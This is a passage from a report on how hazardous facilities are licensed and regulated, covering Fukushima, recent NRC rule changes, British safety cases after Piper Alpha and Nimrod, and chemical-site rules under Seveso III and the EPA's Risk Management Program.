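When Japan licensed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, the design allowed for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. The figure came from waves that reached a port near the site in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), later raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and on 11 March 2011 the water at the site reached roughly 14 to 15 metres.

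The reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, and diesel generators started when the outside power failed. The sea then flooded the basements that held most of the generators and switchgear. Each reactor had backup generators, as the single-failure rule would require, but one wave disabled all of them at the four oldest reactors. Cooling stopped, three cores melted, and hydrogen from the cladding blew apart three reactor buildings.

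The standard was too low, and people in the system had reason to know it. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a type of earthquake government seismologists considered possible could cause a tsunami as high as 15.7 metres at the site. It commissioned further study but built no new defences. It gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, officials had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but had not made TEPCO act. In the 1990s safety officials had asked operators to help write the justification for excluding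 long blackouts from the rules. Japanese law at the time gave the regulator no clear power to impose new standards on old reactors.

A better standard might not have saved the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held, by three votes to one, that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the tsunami estimated in 2008. The real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction, so they concluded that it would have flooded the site anyway. The dissenting judge thought a competent regulator would also have required watertight rooms. The dissent seems closer to defence in depth, which here means planning for the wall to fail. The Onagawa plant was nearer the epicentre, but a wave of about 13 metres did not overwhelm it because its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres high, far above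 what their early estimates required.

Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012. Its 2013 standards bind existing reactors, and owners had to prove compliance before restarting them. The regulator first refused a restart in November 2024, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building.

The American response to Fukushima shows how the backfit rule is applied. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long blackout, and justified the order as necessary for adequate protection. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. The staff calculated that the filters would cost more than their measurable benefit, so they argued for them on grounds of defence in depth. The commissioners finally rejected the filters in 2015. In January 2019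 they voted three to two that a new rule would not require the emergency equipment to withstand the floods and earthquakes in the plants' updated hazard studies. The majority preferred to deal with such hazards plant by plant.

### Executive Order 14300 and the new rules

Executive Order 14300, which led to the proposal to abolish ALARA, also required the NRC to revise all its other regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. At the signing in May 2025, Joe Dominguez, head of the utility Constellation, complained that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). In March 2026 the commissioners approved Part 53, a separate project that the NRC had begun before the order and that offers a voluntary third route to a licence. Campbell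 (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to deciding which equipment matters for safety, whereas in Parts 50 and 52 it mostly supports other methods.

The NRC announced its main licensing proposal on 1 July 2026. It contains 17 sets of changes, which the NRC estimates would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Renewed licences could last 40 years instead of 20, and companies could build reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of social risks and benefits justified it. Companies could also begin building certain parts of a plant under a general licence as soon as the NRC had accepted their application for review, so some of the spending that worried Justice Douglas would come before even the first safety decision.

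The proposal would also sort accidents by the expected frequency of the event that starts them. The applicant would analyse the more frequent accidents with the traditional cautious methods. For rarer ones, it would use a realistic analysis that assumes equipment works unless the event itself disables it. It would not have to analyse accidents too rare to be credible, unless a specific regulation covers them. The frequency thresholds would be in guidance, which the NRC can revise more easily than a regulation and which an applicant may depart from if it justifies doing so.

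Cautious analysis of very unlikely events costs money that might prevent more harm elsewhere, so it makes sense to analyse less likely events less strictly. But this approach depends on accurate frequency estimates. The 3.1-metre tsunami that Fukushima was designed to withstand was also estimated from data, and the data covered too short a period.

An applicant could also propose its own way of meeting many fixed limits, where it now needs an exemption. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and unpredictable, according to Power Magazine. He has a point about new designs, since much of the regulation on what an application must contain dates from 1968 and assumes a water-cooled reactor. An alternative would be easier to request than an exemption but would face a stricter safety test. According to NRC slides from August 2026, the applicant would have to show the same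 level of safety as the existing limit provides, while an exemption requires only that there be no undue risk.

Public comment closed on 31 August, and the NRC planned to publish the final rule in December 2026. Goldberg (2026) reports that on 11 September the NRC announced another proposed overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight.

The NRC published its final rules on hearings on 3 November 2026, and they apply to cases it announces from 3 December. According to National Law Review (2026), the rules sort contested cases by complexity, and the NRC expects most to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. After public comment, the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits of a contention before a board had admitted it. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) presents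 the supporters' case that the old hearings were "formalistic, lengthy and costly" and often concerned matters with little bearing on safety.

A hearing can now begin soon after the board admits a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC's general counsel said the hearing would end no later than that review. This removes a source of delay, but opponents may have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's full safety evaluation. Anyone who finds a new problem after the hearing's scheduled completion date will have to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. Such a timetable would leave little room for the kind of lengthy cross-examination that revealed doubts inside the AEC during the cooling dispute of the 1970s.

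On 17 November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and no longer automatically review licence renewals. It would also lose the right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC treated the change as uncontroversial, so it takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it. The committee would still review new designs, where an outside opinion is worth most, but in the past it has also addressed general questions that no single application had raised, for example by proposing the first limit on core damage.

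Critics mainly question whether the NRC can still check applications independently at this speed. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors run under the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Heritage Foundation and two reactor developers as supporters, and the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies from Oregon and New York as sceptics. Some opponents argued that classified data could shield a design from civilian scrutiny. The agency replied that it would still do its own review, and added wording confirming that safety standards had not changed.

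Reviews also need skilled staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster licensing but warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independence. The loss of staff seems the most serious objection, because the new rules replace many fixed limits with applicants' arguments for their own designs, and judging those arguments takes more skill than comparing a number with a limit.

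## Safety cases, in which the operator argues that the plant is safe

For decades, British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil have set broad goals and published relatively few detailed design rules. The operator decides how to meet the goals, explains its reasoning in a safety case, and must convince the regulator before it may proceed. This approach suits unusual designs, which rules written for older designs would not fit. It also leaves much of the risk analysis to a company that has an interest in being approved.

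### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a true-or-false statement about the plant, such as "the crew can escape a fire". The evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, shows that the claim is true. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones that need their own arguments, so a full case branches like a tree. Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop, of the London consultancy Adelard, helped to popularise this layout in the 1990s. It draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 analysis of everyday arguments.

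Take an invented gas platform where the crew sleep next to the compressors, with a fire wall in between. The operator claims that a compressor fire will kill people in the living quarters less than once in 10,000 years. Records from similar platforms suggest that a large leak will catch fire once in 1,000 years. In furnace tests, 99 wall panels out of 100 held back the heat for an hour, and in timed drills the crew reached the lifeboats in 40 minutes. The operator argues that people in the quarters will die only if the wall fails, which gives a yearly frequency of

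1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

All of this evidence is genuine, but the case fails. Leaking gas can explode as well as burn, and a furnace test doesn't show whether a wall will survive a blast. If half of the fires begin with an explosion that knocks the wall down, the frequency is

1/1,000 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = about 1 in 2,000

which is 50 times the operator's figure and five times the limit it claimed to meet. A reviewer who only checked the test certificates would miss this. The weak link is the step from "the wall passed a furnace test" to "the wall will protect the crew". The operator could repair the case by building a blast-resistant wall, or by moving the living quarters to a separate platform.

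### The British site licence

Nobody in Great Britain may install or operate a nuclear reactor on land without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists the 36 standard conditions attached to a licence, which cover matters from staff training to radioactive waste. Most set goals, and the licensee makes its own arrangements for meeting them, for example in maintenance or emergencies. ONR then judges whether those arrangements are adequate. Under condition 23, the licensee must produce a safety case for its operations and derive operating limits from it. These limits serve much the same purpose as the technical specifications in an American licence. Under condition 15, the licensee must review the plant's safety periodically, typically every ten years.

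ONR can grant the licence well before construction, and before the applicant has finished the safety case for building the reactor. To get the licence, the applicant must show that the site is suitable and that the applicant has the people and procedures to manage nuclear safety. ONR may ask it to spend a period "shadow working", which means running the organisation as if the licence were already in force.

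ONR controls the later stages through hold points, which the project may not pass without ONR's consent. They typically include pouring the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, bringing fuel to the site, and starting the first chain reaction. At each hold point, the licensee submits a safety case for the next stage. The standard for a particular reactor therefore develops in steps, partly in the operator's own documents, but each step comes before the activity it governs. Justice Douglas's worry about money already spent still applies to the last hold points, though the first ones let ONR object while a mistake is cheap to correct.

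A reactor designer can get an opinion even earlier, through generic design assessment. This voluntary process has up to three steps of increasing detail, and a design that passes all three receives an acceptance that is generally valid for ten years. The designer must assume a range of site conditions, such as the severity of earthquakes and floods. If the real site falls outside that range, the licence applicant must do more analysis or change the design. A company can skip the process and have its design assessed during licensing, but ONR considers this very risky commercially. ONR will not accept a proposal that has had no early design review.

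To judge a safety case, inspectors compare it with ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. These are guidance for inspectors rather than rules for operators, though operators naturally read them to find out what inspectors will ask. In July 2026 ONR (2026) published a draft revision that shortens the principles and changes the level of radiation below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. For a member of the public, that level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, or from 0.002 to 0.01 rem. Using the same estimate as for the American dose limit, the yearly risk of a fatal cancer at the old level is

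0.002 × 5/10,000 = 1 in a million

and at the new one it is 5 in a million. The old level therefore matched the risk that British policy calls "broadly acceptable", and the new one is five times higher. ONR justifies the change partly by how accurately anyone can measure such small doses. Operators would still have a legal duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, but they would face less pressure from inspectors to do so. Consultation closed on 18 September. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026, and to update the risk levels once it has the findings of the government's expert panel on tolerable risk.

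### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Light liquid hydrocarbons escaped through a loose cover plate and exploded. The blast broke through the fire walls, which were not designed to resist explosions. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil, and the gas pipelines connected to Piper Alpha burst in the heat. The accident killed 167 people, many of them overcome by smoke in the living quarters while they waited for rescue.

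Piper Alpha had a written procedure that should have stopped anyone from starting the pump, but the staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the regulator as well as the operator, Occidental. The Department of Energy was responsible for both rapid oil production and the workers' safety, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The Independent reports that Cullen also blamed the department for keeping to narrow, prescriptive regulations made under a 1971 law. Onshore, Britain had adopted broader goals in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Cullen thought the department's approach had held back offshore safety by many years.

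Cullen concluded that inspectors checked equipment against rules but did not ask whether the company was managing its dangers. *Offshore Engineer* makes the related criticism that under prescriptive systems an operator can comply with the letter of the rules and do nothing more. Cullen's report of November 1990 recommended moving offshore safety to the HSE and requiring a safety case for every installation. The government accepted the recommendations in full, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament.

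HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the rules that followed, which required the operator of each platform or drilling rig to show that its safety management was adequate and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents as far as reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation unless the HSE had accepted its safety case. Existing installations could keep running while the HSE assessed their cases. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that companies submitted 215 cases for existing installations and designs, all but one on time.

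Prescriptive rules remained alongside safety cases. In 1989, before Cullen had reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. This dealt directly with one of the ways the fire had spread, without requiring an elaborate argument from each operator. The government later added regulations on fires, explosions, wells and structures to support the safety cases.

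People disagreed about whether the new system was too strict. In a survey for the HSE, managers' most common worry was that the supporting regulations would bring back prescriptive rules. Charles Woolfson, an academic critic of the industry, thought companies had too much freedom. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, he argued that they resisted any regulation with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to keep wide discretion. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer a goal to a costly rule, though their resistance doesn't show that every specific target was a good idea.

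### Whether the North Sea became safer

The HSE estimated the effect on risk using thirteen safety cases that gave figures for before and after the planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across the thirteen installations was 4 a year before the improvements and 1.2 after, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These were predictions calculated by the operators and their contractors, and there is reason to doubt them. The thirteen installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If everyone offshore had faced the risk calculated for these installations, the industry would have had about 50 deaths a year before the improvements. The Piper Alpha deaths, spread over the two decades or so of British offshore production before 1988, average about 8 a year, and other accidents did not bring the total anywhere near 50. Either these installations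 were unusually dangerous or the calculations overstated the risk. The HSE argued that many such errors would cancel out when comparing risk before and after the improvements, which is plausible if the same errors affect both figures.

The effects of the regulations are also hard to separate from those of everything else that happened after the disaster. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the HSE. Nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. The companies also had business reasons to modernise old platforms. The HSE acknowledged that it could not separate these effects exactly.

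Later figures are based on accidents and leaks rather than predictions. HSE counted more than 100 major and significant oil and gas leaks a year in the late 1990s, 61 in 2008–09 and 85 the following year. The long-term fall is encouraging because a fire or explosion usually starts with a leak. But much of the fall came several years after safety cases were introduced, and the industry also ran separate campaigns to reduce leaks. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspectors checked how well companies maintained nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate. They found wide differences between companies, and important safety equipment in poor condition on many installations.

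British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. One such accident in about 20 years of production suggests a rate of 1 in 20 a year. At that rate the expected number in the 30 years after 1995 is 1.5, and the chance of having none is

e^(−1.5) = 22%

So a run of 30 years without a disaster would not be surprising even if the regulations had achieved nothing.

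Complying cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE economists had predicted benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents rather than from avoiding another catastrophe. At the time of the evaluation, companies could quantify only a small part of these benefits. The evidence suggests that offshore work became safer after Piper Alpha and that the safety case regulations probably helped, but nobody has shown how much.

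### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when leaking fuel touched a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

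Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the loss of the aircraft for the government, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

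Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports them and overlook evidence that doesn't (confirmation bias). She argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could become unsafe.

How much this matters depends on how easily someone could write a convincing case for an unsafe plant. Suppose that 1 design in 10 is unsafe, and that 95% of safe designs and 60% of unsafe ones produce a case that convinces the regulator. Among the designs with convincing cases, the share that are unsafe is

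(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6%

so all that work has reduced the chance of an unsafe design only from 10% to 6.6%. If tougher reviewers let through only 10% of the unsafe designs, the share falls to 1.2%. Some specialists now ask authors to list reasons why each claim might be false and to answer them in the case. This should help, although an author who misses a danger may also miss the objection that would reveal it.

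The regulator therefore needs people who understand the plant about as well as the operator does. They are hard to find and keep, particularly for a new technology, where most of the experts may work for the applicant. ONR charges applicants for its time, which helps pay for expertise, but it warns that it has limited staff and may have to schedule applications around other work. The operator can lack expertise too. Offshore companies often hired contractors to calculate risks because they couldn't do it themselves. To guard against this lack of expertise, ONR requires a licensee to employ enough experts of its own to specify, supervise and judge its contractors' work.

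The offshore record shows that a competent regulator can find real faults in a safety case. By March 1995 the HSE had raised 588 issues that would or might prevent acceptance, and operators had resolved 545 of them. Some operators replaced mooring lines or improved the fire protection on escape routes. The owner of one drilling rig had not shown that the risks were tolerable and was unwilling to commit to improvements. The owner withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The Nimrod safety case did not get comparable scrutiny, because the ministry that accepted it also operated the aircraft. The ministry set up a separate aviation safety authority in 2010.

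Leveson also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The North Sea figures don't really resolve this objection, but the evidence for prescriptive rules is often no better. The steamboat law of 1852, for example, also changed several things at once. An entirely new design may have no tested rulebook to compare with a safety case, which makes a safety case useful but doesn't make the operator's argument any more likely to be right.

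The complaint about paperwork has had the most effect on British policy. Even in the 1990s, when the Aberdeen researchers surveyed 1,102 offshore workers for the HSE, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought the HSE wrote the cases, and almost one in four thought the cases were HSE instructions to make improvements. Safety cases are supposed to help people run platforms safely, but they had evidently not reached many of the workers.

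Nuclear safety cases have a similar problem. The government's 2025 taskforce on nuclear regulation named their disproportionate size and complexity as a key issue, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change*. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single guide for inspectors to replace two older ones, and said that cases should again become practical documents that operators use. Under the draft principles, cases should also contain less detail where the hazard is smaller. Haddon-Cave had asked for much the same. Operators may cut unfavourable evidence along with the repetition, so inspectors will still need to ask for the calculations and test results behind a short case.

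## Permission to build and run a chemical plant

Factories and storage depots on land hold the same kinds of fuel that burned on Piper Alpha, often much closer to houses. The European Union and the United States both require the operator of such a site to analyse its dangers. In the European Union, the operator of a large new site must send the analysis to a public authority before building the site or starting it up, and the authority must respond. In the United States, the operator does the analysis, carries out its own check of the finished plant and starts it up.

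### Flixborough and Seveso

On Saturday 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire. The works made a raw material for nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. In March the staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor, so they removed it and bridged the gap with the temporary pipe. The works had no senior mechanical engineer, and nobody properly calculated the forces on the pipe. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. After two months the pipe gave way, and tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Many more would have died if the offices had not been almost empty.

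Britain already licensed the storage of petrol and similar liquids. The licences at Flixborough covered 8,500 gallons of naphtha and petrol, while the plant held about 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane. But licensing the storage tanks would not have revealed a badly designed pipe between two reactors.

On 10 July 1976, a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant near Milan overheated after the staff had left a batch unfinished for the weekend. A safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very poisonous by-product, over the town of Seveso. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. The company took more than a week to confirm that the cloud contained dioxin, and the first families left their homes about two weeks after the release.

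The first Seveso Directive, adopted in 1982, dealt mainly with this ignorance by requiring operators of the most hazardous sites to tell the authorities what they kept there and how it could cause a major accident. The second, in 1996, added requirements on safety management and land-use planning. According to legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards [EU]*, the second directive also cut the list of named substances from 180 to 50 but added general categories, which in practice made the law broader. The current law, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, has applied since June 2015.

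### How quantities decide the tier

Seveso III applies to a site if the quantity of dangerous substances there reaches a threshold. The test is based on hazard, so the authority does not have to estimate the risk first. Each substance has a lower and an upper threshold, which divide sites into two tiers. For chlorine, the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes. For methyl isocyanate, 0.15 tonnes is enough to put a site in the upper tier. About 40 tonnes of that gas escaped at Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people.

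The thresholds also depend on how the operator keeps a substance. A site that keeps a flammable liquid above its boiling point, like the cyclohexane in the Flixborough reactors, enters the upper tier at 50 tonnes. If the liquid is cool and fire is the only danger, the threshold can be 50,000 tonnes. Operators must also count substances that could foreseeably form if they lost control of a process, such as the dioxin at Seveso.

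Suppose that a site holds 120 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, 10 tonnes of hydrogen and 1,500 tonnes of methanol. Their upper-tier thresholds are 200, 50 and 5,000 tonnes. No single substance reaches its threshold, so the operator adds the fractions:

120/200 + 10/50 + 1,500/5,000 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1

The total is at least 1, so the site is in the upper tier. This sum covers fire and explosion, and the operator calculates separate sums for poisons and for dangers to the environment.

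Cutting the petroleum gas to 95 tonnes would reduce the total to 0.975 and move the site into the lower tier. The rule thus gives operators an incentive to store smaller quantities of dangerous material. But an operator that does this by taking smaller, more frequent deliveries shifts part of the hazard onto the roads, where the Directive does not apply.

The European Union's list of thresholds also covers unclassified substances. The operator provisionally assigns such a substance to the category it most resembles, so Seveso III applies to a plant that handles it even before the list has an entry for it. Public approval of new substances is a separate matter.

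### The safety report and the authority's answer

A lower-tier operator must notify the authority and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report, which resembles a safety case. The report describes the site, its surroundings, its management and the largest quantity of each dangerous substance likely to be present. It also sets out the possible major accidents, with their probability or the conditions that would cause them, and maps the areas they could affect. The operator must review past accidents involving the same substances and processes, and explain what it has done to prevent similar ones.

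The standard behind the report is goal-based. The operator must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove at any time that it has done so. The Directive sets no numerical limit on risk.

The operator of a new site must submit the report a reasonable time before construction or operation, and the authority must give its conclusions before the operator begins. The authority must forbid operation if the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient". It may also forbid operation if the operator has missed the deadline for a required report. The operator can appeal.

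Britain kept its version of these rules, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), after leaving the European Union. Under the heading *Purposes of safety reports*, the 2015 regulations bar operators from starting to build or run a new upper-tier site until they have received the authority's conclusions. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (1999) already required a first report before construction.

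The operator has to wait for the authority's conclusions, but COMAH does not require them to be favourable. The operator carries the burden of proof, as it would under a licence, but after the review the plant may run unless the authority prohibits it. Some countries, such as Germany and France, also require a separate permit for many hazardous plants.

Existing sites can keep operating while they write their reports. Upper-tier sites already under the previous Directive had until June 2016 to submit theirs. A site that comes under the rules later without building or changing anything, for instance because officials reclassify a substance, has two years. Every upper-tier operator must review its report at least every five years and after any major accident.

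Authorities rarely use their strongest power, which is to stop a site from operating. The European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counts 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. Over the four years from 2019, nine countries stopped 67 sites from operating, or 0.6% of the total. This could mean that most operators prepare well or that inspectors are lenient. Inspectors visited only about 65% of upper-tier sites every year. For the rest, they based the frequency of visits on an assessment of the hazards, which the Directive allows. The Directive also requires authorities to test emergency plans for surrounding areas every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21% of the plans. Most blamed the pandemic.

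A review before start-up would not necessarily have prevented the Flixborough explosion, because the staff installed the bypass pipe years after the plant opened. Today a British operator would have to revise its safety report and send the revision to the authority before making a change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. This works only if somebody recognises that the change is significant, and the managers at Flixborough treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job.

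A safety report can also omit the accident that later happens. In September 2001 about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser works in Toulouse, killing 31 people. The works was an upper-tier site, but its safety studies did not cover an explosion in the shed that held this material, much of which had failed quality checks. In 2003 the European Union added an entry for reject ammonium nitrate, and a site holding 50 tonnes or more of it is now in the upper tier.

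### Houses around the site

Keeping people at a distance limits the harm from an accident even when the operator has overlooked something. Seveso III requires governments to control where new sites go, how existing ones change and what anyone builds near them. Governments must aim in the long term to keep appropriate distances between hazardous sites and homes, but the Directive does not specify a distance. People likely to be affected by a particular project have a right to comment before a decision is made.

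According to the official note reprinted in Arco Services' *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, COMAH leaves out these provisions, and Britain deals with them through planning law. A company that wants to keep more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance needs "hazardous substances consent", usually from the local council. Keeping that much without consent is an offence.

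Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises councils on building near hazardous sites. It draws up to three zones around each site, often setting the boundaries where a person's calculated chance of receiving a dangerous dose of heat, blast or poison is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. It generally advises against housing in the inner zone, and against very large schools or hospitals in any of the three. The council decides and can reject the advice.

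Planning control is much better at keeping new houses away from plants than at removing existing ones. After the Toulouse explosion, France passed a law in 2003 that lets the state restrict building around upper-tier sites, require houses to be strengthened and, in the worst places, buy people out. A country that sets its safety distances after a town has grown up around a plant has to pay for measures like these.

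### American rules without federal approval

In 1990 the U.S. Congress told two federal agencies to write rules on chemical accidents. OSHA, the workplace regulator in the benzene case, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for the public outside the plant, adopted its Risk Management Program in 1996. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that the EPA based its requirements for the most hazardous processes on OSHA's standard.

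Under process safety management, an operator with more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical must assemble a team that understands the process. The team identifies what could go wrong, considers what would happen if the safeguards failed, and recommends improvements. The operator must repeat this analysis at least every five years. It must also have a written procedure for managing changes to equipment, which would have applied to the Flixborough pipe.

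Before a new plant starts up, the company must carry out a safety review. Its own staff confirm that the plant was built as designed, that operating and emergency procedures are in place, that operators are trained, and that the hazard analysis's recommendations have been dealt with. The review resembles a hold point, but the company decides whether the plant passes and does not have to send OSHA the result.

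The EPA program also requires a risk management plan, including an estimate of how far the worst release could spread. The operator must file the plan by the day the site first holds more than the threshold quantity. The EPA can audit the plan and demand changes, but no federal agency has to approve the plan or the hazard analysis before the plant starts. A plant may still need state or local permits, such as building or air pollution permits, and a few local authorities review safety programs more closely.

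There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The operator usually knows its process best, and an agency that had to approve thousands of analyses might approve many without much thought. The operator also remains clearly responsible for the result. But an outsider may not look at the analysis until something has gone wrong.

### West, Texas

A fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, on the evening of 17 April 2013. About twenty minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. C&EN's *US EPA rescinds chemical industry safety provisions* (2019) reports that 15 people died, most of them emergency responders, and that the blast damaged a school, a nursing home and an apartment building. Investigators have not agreed on what started the fire, but it spread easily because the company kept the fertiliser in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers.

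The company had filed a risk management plan for another product, ammonia, which is on the EPA's list. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list, and process safety management did not cover it. OSHA had last inspected the depot in 1985. The firefighters killed by the ammonium nitrate had therefore gone to the site without a plan for it.

The accident exposed a gap in the list as well as the lack of prior approval. European rules might not have worked much better. Seveso III sets the lower-tier threshold for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate at 1,250 tonnes, far more than the depot held. Counting its ammonia as well might have put the depot in the lower tier, but that tier requires no safety report. A planning rule that kept the school and the nursing home away from the depot would have helped more.

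### The 2024 rule and the proposal to undo it

After the 2013 fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules, and the EPA amended its Risk Management Program in January 2017. According to the EPA's history of the programme, most of the 2017 rule never took effect, and the agency withdrew much of it in 2019. It restored and extended many of the requirements in March 2024. Neither the 2017 rule nor the 2024 rule added ammonium nitrate to the programme's list of regulated substances.

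The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most hazardous processes to study safer technologies, and some must also adopt at least one practical improvement. After certain accidents, operators must investigate the root cause and hire an independent auditor. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the deadline for most of these duties is 10 May 2027, and updated risk management plans are due a year later.

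On 24 February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to remove or weaken much of this. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), the agency proposed either to abolish the requirement for independent audits or to keep it only for sites with two reportable accidents in five years. Companies would no longer have to give hazard information to members of the public who ask for it, and the EPA would publish a more limited set of data instead, partly for security reasons.

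The study of safer technologies would apply only to new processes, but in every industry. The EPA argues that such studies work best at the design stage. This is probably true, since replacing a dangerous chemical is cheaper before the plant is built. A study at that stage would also come before the plant operates, which is when a licensing authority would want it. But existing plants would be exempt, and they can run for decades.

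The EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports. The fall came before the 2024 duties applied, which suggests that accidents can become rarer without them. But it is weak evidence about disasters, because the count gives a small leak the same weight as an explosion that destroys a neighbourhood. The EPA also plans to drop explicit requirements on floods and other natural hazards, on the grounds that these hazards were involved in only about 3% of reportable accidents. That figure also ignores severity, and tsunamis would have accounted for an even smaller share of reactor incidents before one caused the Fukushima disaster.

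The change was still a proposal on 7 August 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Operators must comply with the 2024 version by next May unless the EPA changes the rule or postpones the deadline. In October the agency postponed a related rule, on plans for the worst chemical spills into water, from 2027 to 2030. National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) notes that covered sites that open after 1 June 2030 will have to submit their plans before they start operating.

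### The Chemical Safety Board

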